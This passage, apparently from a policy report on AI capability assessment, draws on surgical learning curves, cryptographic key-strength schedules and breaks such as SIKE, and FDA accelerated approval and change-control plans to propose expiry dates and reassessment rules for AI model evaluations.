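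A Dutch trial of stomach cancer surgery led to this kind of argument. It compared two operations in 996 patients and found more complications after the newer one, known as D2, although earlier studies had found no such increase. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning D2 during the trial. To reduce this problem, a British trial of keyhole hernia repair accepted only surgeons who had done ten such repairs, and then had them demonstrate their competence in five more under supervision.

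Fifteen operations may be far too few for some procedures. Cook cites a study of more than 7,000 men who had their prostates removed because of cancer. The cancer came back within five years less often when the surgeon had more experience, and the recurrence rate kept falling even after a surgeon had performed many operations. Researchers who waited for every surgeon to stop improving might wait for most of a career, and they would need five more years to see each patient's outcome.

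Most measurements of learning are weaker than that one. Ramsay, Grant and colleagues (2000), in *Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies*, found 272 studies that formally assessed a learning curve. In 64% of them, the data came from a single operator or institution, and only 2% used data from a randomised trial. The most common method was to compare early and late groups of patients in a series. This can show that results improved, but it is a poor way to find out when they will stop improving.

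### When IDEAL counts an operation as stable

The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009 and updated in 2019, divides the development of an operation into stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Research done before the operation is first tried on a patient is sometimes called stage 0.

| Stage | What surgeons do | What they need before going further |
|---|---|---|
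| 1. Idea | Try the operation on a very small number of patients | Evidence that it can work and that more patients should have it |
| 2a. Development | Refine it on a few selected patients | A technique and results that are stable in the original team's hands |
| 2b. Exploration | Perform it in several hospitals and record the results | Agreement on what the operation is and how to test it |
| 3. Assessment | Compare it with standard treatment, usually in a randomised trial | Results good enough to justify wider use |
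| 4. Long-term study | Follow patients through registries | |

The framework includes two checks for stability. The first, at the end of stage 2a, is whether one team has stopped making important changes to the operation. This isn't enough for a randomised trial, because surgeons elsewhere may perform the operation differently or get worse results. By the end of stage 2b, according to *Surgical innovation in ophthalmology*, surgeons should have agreed on a standard technique with its accepted variants, the patients it is for, the outcomes to measure and the treatment to compare it with. They must also be willing to take part in a trial.

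*Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes how a Dutch team tracked changes during stage 2a to the operation it had developed for removing the oesophagus partly through the neck. The team divided the operation into four phases and filled in an online form after each patient, recording how satisfied they were with each step, what they had changed and what to improve next time. They aimed for a technique stable enough for other surgeons to copy. From the forms, they could see whether the changes were becoming smaller and rarer, but they still had to judge when the changes were small enough.

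Surgeons also have duties while they wait, according to the recommendations described in *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations*. They should tell the hospital before they first try a new operation. They should report failures as well as successes, ideally in a free online register, and register a protocol for the development study before they recruit patients.

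Few surgeons have to follow the IDEAL framework's recommendations. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation of innovative invasive procedures* finds that the framework is not widely used and that researchers sometimes apply it incorrectly. Researchers also have to decide which stage an operation has reached to know which kind of study to run, so a surgeon who wants to avoid a trial can say that the operation is still in development.

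### Too early until it is too late

Martin Buxton, a British health economist, described the resulting problem in a remark now known as Buxton's law. He said it is always too early for rigorous evaluation "until, unfortunately, it's suddenly too late". Ramsay and colleagues explain how this happens. At first, innovators argue that a trial would be unfair because the technique is still improving. By the time it has stabilised, weak evidence has convinced them that it works, and they argue that it would be unethical to withhold it from half the patients. There may be no time between these two stages when they would agree to a trial.

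Keyhole removal of the gallbladder followed this pattern. Pioneers reported good results, newspapers publicised them and patients asked for the new operation. *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies* (Mowatt, Bower and colleagues, 1997) reports that researchers abandoned one proposed trial partly because surgeons already felt obliged to offer the treatment they believed was better. Another operation, tying off an artery in the chest to relieve angina, was popular until two small trials found it no better than a sham operation, about 20 years after surgeons first proposed it.

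Mowatt and colleagues looked for the best time to begin assessing a fast-changing technology and did not find one. They concluded that researchers can usually recognise the right point on a learning curve only afterwards, when surgeons may no longer be willing to take part in a trial. They also could not say how often to repeat an assessment, or how much a technology has to change before it needs reassessing.

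In a chapter of Johnston and Sussex's *Surgical Research and Development in the NHS* (2000), Buxton himself fairly presents the case for waiting. Critics of an early evaluation of heart transplants had argued that the operation could never become cost-effective unless somebody paid for the period of learning. The whole hospital team had to learn, including nurses who had to work out how to care for transplant patients. Buxton accepts that this learning needs funding, but thinks research money should stop once surgeons are merely performing an operation while claiming to be still developing it.

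Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, thought researchers shouldn't wait at all. He first proposed in 1968 that they randomise from the first patient, according to the James Lind Library's *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*. As Cook describes his argument, nobody knows at that point which treatment is better, so random allocation gives every patient a fair chance of getting the better one. A surgeon also can't properly inform the first patients about the risks, because nobody has measured them yet.

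Randomisation would have protected some patients in the invented trial. The first 20 people on whom each surgeon performs the new operation face a 20% risk of complications, twice the risk of the old one. If surgeons switch to the new operation, everyone faces the higher risk. With randomisation, half of them have the old operation, and the surgeons find out about the difference in risk.

But the surgeons might then give up on an operation that would have reduced the risk to 6%. Early results can also convince them that one treatment is better, which makes a later trial harder to run. Chalmers's approach is therefore much more useful for protecting the first patients than for evaluating the mature technique. An early trial and a later one would test the technique at both stages, if surgeons could be persuaded to run two.

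### Tracker trials

*Trials and fast changing technologies* (Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues, 2000) proposed a single trial that starts early and continues while the treatment changes. One example is a repair for a swollen aorta, the body's main artery, in which an expandable stent holds a fabric tube in place inside the artery. A team first showed in 1991 that this repair could work. Several competing devices followed, with changes almost every month, so a conventional trial could easily have produced a result for a device that nobody used any more.

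In a tracker trial, researchers keep assigning patients at random to the new treatment or the standard one. When a new version appears, they add it to the trial and record which version each patient received. *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies* (2008) describes the protocols as flexible, with repeated analyses during the trial and no fixed number of patients. Once the treatment is stable, the researchers can continue with a conventional trial.

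Suppose that such a trial follows a device through three versions, with these complication rates.

| Version | New device | Standard operation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28 of 200 (14%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Second | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Third | 12 of 200 (6%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The separate rows suggest that the device began worse than the standard operation and became better, although the last row alone shows no difference. However, each version has only 200 patients, so the third version's 4-point advantage has a 95% interval from about 1 point worse to 9 points better. If the standard operation and the mix of patients stayed the same throughout, the researchers can compare the third version with all 600 patients who had the standard operation, which narrows the interval to roughly 0 to 8 points. When the device changes faster,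 each version has fewer patients, and it is harder to tell whether the latest one is an improvement.

According to Cook, nobody had run a complete tracker trial by 2009, although British trials of the aortic repair had adopted some features of the design. Adaptive platform trials have since made part of the idea practical. *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses in adaptive clinical trials* recommends a master protocol that lets researchers add and drop treatments without redesigning the whole trial. This solves much of the administrative problem, but it doesn't increase the number of patients available for each version.

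### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The worker's shoulder stopped improving because healing has limits, and her doctor knew from other patients roughly when to expect that. The hypothetical AI model's score also seemed to level off, until a new search method raised it again. A developer has far fewer comparable cases to learn from than a doctor does.

Maximum medical improvement (MMI) also describes a single patient, who receives known treatments from doctors who can examine her again. If she refuses shoulder surgery, the doctor may rate her shoulder as it is. It would be a mistake to rate a model only with the scaffold its testers used, because an attacker could use a better one.

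Surgery is a closer comparison because an operation's results depend on who performs it, just as a model's score depends on who elicits it. But IDEAL's first test of stability covers one team, and its second covers trained surgeons who work in hospitals and may report their results. A model's developer doesn't know most of its users. Some will try methods that no tester has thought of, and those with a downloaded copy needn't tell anyone what they found.

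An early trial makes a new operation look worse than it will eventually be, so its inventor wants to wait. An AI developer who wants to avoid safeguards has the opposite incentive, because an early test makes a model look weaker than it will eventually be. A regulator therefore can't expect developers to point out that their testers were still learning how to use the model.

### A horizon, interim provision and grounds for reopening

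Injury assessment is still a useful example of how to report a result. A finding of MMI covers about a year, and a capability assessment could also state how long it applies. That period would have to be shorter, perhaps two or three months for the invented model. Like the stabilisation conditions for AI, the assessment would also have to name an actor and a budget. A doctor can leave these out because there is only one patient.

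The worker received $600 a week from the start, before anyone knew how bad the permanent damage would be. Precautionary safeguards likewise protect against a model's risks before anyone knows how serious they are. The compensation scheme adds a definite end to the interim period, because a named doctor has to decide that the worker has reached MMI. A developer could similarly name the person who will decide when a precautionary classification ends. An outside assessor would be preferable, since the developer, like an insurer, has a financial interest in the date.

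A developer should also fix the grounds for reopening in advance, such as a new method that greatly improves a comparable model.

Tracker trials suggest a way to look for such gains continuously. A developer could keep last year's weights and rerun them on a fixed set of tasks with each important new scaffold. This is easier than in surgery, because the developer can reuse exactly the same weights, while a surgeon who has done 200 operations can't become a beginner again. Several years of reruns would give forecasters the clean measurements of later gains that they now lack. The tasks would have to stay private and hard enough that scores don't reach 100%.

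*Trials of Intervention Principles* argues that researchers testing a health app should let its developers keep improving it during the trial and evaluate the principle behind it, because a frozen version is often out of date when the results arrive. That makes sense for finding out whether a kind of treatment helps people on average. With a dangerous capability, one unusually effective version is enough to cause harm, so a developer should summarize the results by the best score that any method achieves, rather than the average.

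After a reassessment, an insurer can pay a worker more for her shoulder injury, and a hospital can stop offering an operation. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back if a later test finds a dangerous capability.

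## Fields that approve now and review later: cryptography, medicines and medical software

In cryptography, medicines and medical software, authorities approve products on incomplete evidence and review them later, because they can't always wait the way doctors wait for an injury to settle before rating it. Banks need encryption today, although attacks on it will keep improving, and a patient with a fast-growing cancer may die before researchers finish a full trial of a new drug.

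### Security strength and expiry dates

Cryptography is the closest parallel to testing an AI model, because a published algorithm stays the same while attacks on it improve. Similarly, a model with frozen weights can score higher as people find better methods.

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's resistance to attack in bits of security strength. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* that an algorithm has *s* bits of strength if breaking it takes 2^*s* operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. An attacker can always try every key, so a cipher with a 128-bit key has at most 128 bits of strength, and fewer if somebody finds a faster attack.

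NIST, the US standards institute, sets dates after which federal agencies may no longer use weaker algorithms to protect data. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces an older schedule, which ruled out 80-bit algorithms from 2014. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) reproduces a later one, which rules out 112-bit algorithms from 2031. The table also shows how long a hypothetical machine testing a trillion keys per second would take to try every key.

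| Strength | Time to try every key | NIST's rule for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 20 hours | Not allowed |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years | Not allowed since 2014 |
| 112 bits | 165 trillion years | Not allowed from 2031 |
| 128 bits | 11 billion billion years | Allowed |

An attacker with a million of these machines would need two weeks to break 80 bits, but 165 million years to break 112. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attacker with a fixed budget gains half a bit a year and would need 64 years to gain the 32 bits between 80 and 112. NIST can therefore announce dates decades ahead, as long as nobody finds a better attack than trying every key.

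The change is gradual for users too. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft revision of NIST's rules, defines four labels. An "acceptable" algorithm is approved for use. Agencies may still use a "deprecated" one if they accept some risk. They may not use a "disallowed" one to protect new data, but "legacy use" lets them read data it already protects.

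NIST sometimes changes the dates. Keylength's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* lists three-key Triple DES, an older cipher, at 112 bits, but NIST disallowed it for encrypting new data after 2023, seven years before the general date for that strength. Its short blocks can leak information when one key encrypts a lot of data, a weakness unrelated to key length. Barker and Roginsky also propose to relax the 2031 rule for digital signatures and key exchange. Agencies will soon have to replace those algorithms anyway, because a large quantum computer could break them, and NIST wants to spare them from switching twice.

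### The margin inside a cipher

Designers also build in a margin against attacks that use shortcuts. AES, the cipher that has largely replaced Triple DES, scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key has ten. Cryptographers try out attacks on versions with fewer rounds. For years, the best published attacks that were much faster than trying every key reached seven rounds, which left a margin of three rounds.

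This may give users a warning. If somebody broke eight rounds, users could start to replace AES before anyone broke all ten. In July 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. The attack didn't affect systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

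The warning comes only if attackers advance about one round at a time. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will get such warnings about AI capabilities. Cryptography has examples of both gradual and sudden failure.

### DES and SIKE

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher in 1977, with a 56-bit key. The same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key within a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. This was foreseeable from the falling price of computing, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

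SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public network, failed much faster. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers and based it on SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo had published in 2011. On 5 July 2022, after years of public review, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its search for new standards. Later that month, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

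The best general attack known before then took about *p*^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where *p* is a large prime number. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) lists how long the new attack took for each version.

| Version | Steps in the best earlier attack | Time for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | About 2¹⁰⁸ | Under 1 hour |
| SIKEp503 | About 2¹²⁶ | About 2 hours |
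| SIKEp610 | About 2¹⁵² | About 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | About 2¹⁸⁸ | About 20 hours |

A processor core performs very roughly 2⁴³ operations in an hour, so the smallest version lost about 65 bits of strength at once. This comparison is crude because one step of the old attack takes many operations. At half a bit a year, cheaper computing would have taken 130 years to reduce the strength by the same amount.

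The largest version should have been 2⁸⁰ times as hard to break as the smallest, but breaking it took only about 20 times as long. The designers had based their security margin on the attacks they knew, and it gave almost no protection against a different kind. The hypothetical AI model's testers made a similar mistake. Their score levelled off at 34%, but a new search method then raised it to 51%.

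Castryck and Decru based the central step on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, together with information that the two computers have to exchange. They list earlier attacks on unusual versions of the scheme, but nobody had extended those attacks to the versions in NIST's competition.

Jao accepted the result at once. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), he mentioned a possible repair but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse". Within weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to the repaired version.

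The break of SIKE did little damage because NIST hadn't yet made the algorithm a standard. Cryptographers can also use a hybrid to limit the damage from a sudden break. A hybrid combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. Moody and colleagues warn that hybrids add cost and complexity, and that the complexity can create security risks.

NIST had already adopted two standards based on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the underlying mathematics in November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical. But the attack implies that larger versions of the standards add much less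 security than cryptographers had believed, and the panel expects the attack to improve soon.

The panel recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, use hybrids that combine two algorithms, and make each algorithm easy to replace. After SIKE, hybrids and easy replacement look more valuable than a higher security level, which helps if attacks improve gradually. With a hybrid, the second algorithm still helps if the first is broken suddenly.

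### Data that nobody can take back

NIST can disallow an algorithm, but it can't retrieve encrypted data that somebody has already copied. Spies can store the data and decrypt it when better attacks arrive, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Moody and colleagues describe a rule for deciding when to act, called Mosca's theorem. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years needed to switch algorithms, and *Z* the years until an attacker can break the old one. The data is at risk if

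*X* + *Y* > *Z*.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs 10 years to switch to a new encryption algorithm, and expects a quantum computer that can break the old one in 15 years. The last records it encrypts with the old algorithm, in year 10, must stay secret until year 35. A spy who copied them could read them from year 15, for 20 of the 25 years they must stay secret.

Logging in to a computer is different, because an old algorithm is good enough to prove who somebody is as long as nobody can break it at the time, and the owner can switch it off afterwards. A model on the developer's own servers is like the login, because an assessment has to hold only while people can use the model, whereas a model with published weights is like the stolen records.

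The people whose data is at stake bear the risk while organisations switch algorithms. Cryptographers can force a review by breaking a public algorithm. Doing so can make their names, and others can check the result by running the code. NIST forces a review too, because it sets dates by which federal agencies must act even if nobody has broken anything.

Agencies still act slowly. Past algorithm changes have taken 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full use. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that a June 2026 order moved the deadlines for the most important federal systems from 2035 to the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called even 2031 "too late. Way too late." MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map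 as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that government auditors found none of 24 agencies had fully completed the three preparations they examined: listing vulnerable algorithms, estimating the funding, and testing replacements.

### Medicines approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025) explains that the evidence may be a surrogate endpoint, which is a measure, such as a laboratory result or an image, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For example, a trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer, much as a test of an AI model may use a hacking exercise instead of a real attack. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

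Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was on the market for 12 years before the FDA withdrew its approval. The agency approved it in 2011 because women who took it in a trial were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The FDA required a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug also made babies healthier. Few American women joined, partly because they could get the drug outside the trial without risking a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, the maker contested it, and the agency held a hearing in 2022 before withdrawing the approval in April 2023.

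Confirmatory trials are often late, and a maker already selling its drug has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA had granted since 1992. For 104 of them, the makers had not completed the trials, though some of these trials weren't due yet. In 35 of the 104 cases, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, a few by more than five years.

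Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* reports that the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also made it easier for the FDA to withdraw a drug if its maker doesn't pursue the trial diligently, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company that serves the drug industry.

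The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 explains how the agency would use the first power. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, reads it as requiring, by default, that a trial be under way before approval. If a trial is behind schedule, the agency may consider how many patients have joined, how fast others are joining and how many hospitals are taking part. The maker should propose targets for these. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* notes a possible exception for some rare diseases, where a maker may struggle to start a trial so early.

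The FDA has turned down a drug on these grounds. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes a trial that was still comparing doses when the FDA decided on the application, so the confirmatory part had not enrolled anyone. Patients could already get other drugs for the same disease, which made it easier to wait. By contrast, the maker of tofersen, a treatment for a rare form of motor neurone disease, started its confirmatory trial in June 2021, before it applied for approval.

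Starting a trial early doesn't guarantee that it will finish on time. The Makena trial began in 2009, two years before the approval, so the new rule alone wouldn't have prevented the delay. Recruitment targets are more useful, particularly if the maker has to enrol most of the patients before their own doctors can prescribe the drug.

An ongoing trial can also reveal harm. The FDA first approved Tazverik, a cancer drug, in 2020. IntuitionLabs reports that the drug's maker withdrew it for two diseases in June 2026 after a safety problem appeared in its confirmatory trial.

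When the FDA withdraws an approval, the maker can no longer sell the drug for that use, and pharmacies soon run out. Until then, the patients who bear the risk may also benefit from the drug, and they can discuss the risk with a doctor. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model never agreed to the model's release and may have gained nothing from it.

Accelerated approval also has no expiry date, so an ineffective drug stays on sale until the maker withdraws it or the FDA wins its case to remove it. The European Union's conditional approvals expire after a year unless the authorities renew them, so the maker has to return with evidence even if nobody has complained.

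### Medical software with changes approved in advance

A drug stays chemically the same after approval, but a company may want to retrain medical software every few months. The same December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

In a plan for AI software, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part matters most because it sets the data, the test and the passing score before anyone knows how the new version performs.

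Suppose the plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans allows developers to retrain it on images from new scanners. The developers must test each new version on 600 scans that show bleeding and that they haven't used in training. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share the software detects must be above 88%.

| New version | Bleeds found | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
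| Spring | 552 of 600 (92%) | 89.8% to 94.2% | The maker may install it |
| Autumn | 534 of 600 (89%) | 86.5% to 91.5% | The maker must keep the old version |

The autumn version found more than 88% of the bleeds, but the maker can't be confident that the software's true rate is above 88%. A real plan would also limit false alarms, since software that flagged every scan would find every bleed.

Some changes still need a new review:

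- The maker wants a new use for the software, for example to decide which scans a doctor needn't read.
- It wants to make a change that the plan doesn't cover and that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- It wants to change the plan itself, for example by lowering the passing score.

If an update causes trouble, the maker can usually restore the previous version, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. Patients bear the risk that an update passes its test but works badly at their hospital. The review happens on time because the maker can't install a new version until it has passed.

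That works only for changes the maker controls. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the software may miss more bleeds even though nobody has updated it. The maker then has to notice the problem through complaints or monitoring, just as an AI developer has to notice when somebody else publishes a new scaffold.

The FDA finished its guidance on these plans for AI software only in December 2024, so it will take years to learn how often an update passes the agreed tests and still harms patients.

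### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful idea from cryptography is approval that expires automatically. The invented model scored 34%, and its safety margin lasted three months. A regulator could let the developer offer the model's hacking abilities for those three months, then require the developer to switch them off unless a new test supports an extension. The regulator had to argue for Makena's withdrawal while sales continued, whereas with an expiry date the developer has to supply the evidence and will lose customers if its test is late.

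Three months is much shorter than NIST's periods because a developer has no steady rate to plan around, like the half-bit a year in cryptography. The date would also have to move, as NIST's date for Triple DES did, if somebody published a method as effective as the search scaffold.

A developer and a regulator could also agree on a change control plan before release. For the invented model, the plan might allow new scaffolds and budgets of up to 50 million tokens per task, provided the developer first reruns 400 private tasks and its upper estimate for the next three months stays below 50%. The developer would need a new assessment to offer a fine-tuning service, publish the weights or release a successor with four times the effective compute.

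The plan would have to specify how hard the testers must try. A careless test of the bleeding software would probably lower its score and keep it off the market, so its maker wants to test it well. An AI developer that wants to avoid safeguards has an incentive to test carelessly, so the plan should specify the scaffold and the budget, and an outside team should check a sample of the results.

Accelerated approval offers a possible remedy for provisional labels that stay in place too long, such as OpenAI's precautionary High rating in biology. Before a model is released, a regulator could require that a laboratory study has enrolled most of its participants and has a set date for results. This would delay some models, but it would stop developers from promising a study and then putting it off.

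A regulator could also withdraw a hosted AI model, and more effectively than a medicine, because the developer can switch the model off within minutes, while tablets already sold stay in people's homes. But hospitals or banks may depend on the model by then, which would make the regulator reluctant to withdraw it. Cryptographers face the same difficulty when they replace an algorithm. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler suggests measuring readiness by "how quickly their organization can respond" when recommendations change. AI customers could prepare for a withdrawal by keeping an older model ready to take over.

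None of this works for published weights. If the FDA withdraws a drug, the remaining tablets run out, but people can keep using and copying a published model. An expiry date would stop law-abiding companies from using the model, but it wouldn't stop criminals.

AI regulators also lack the records that the other fields have. Cryptographers have watched ciphers decline for about 50 years, and the FDA can learn from three decades of accelerated approvals how often early evidence misleads. A long record helps an authority set ordinary margins and deadlines, although it didn't help anyone predict SIKE's failure. Regulators could start a similar record for AI by requiring developers to publish, whenever an assessment expires, the gain they had forecast and the gain they then measured on the same weights.
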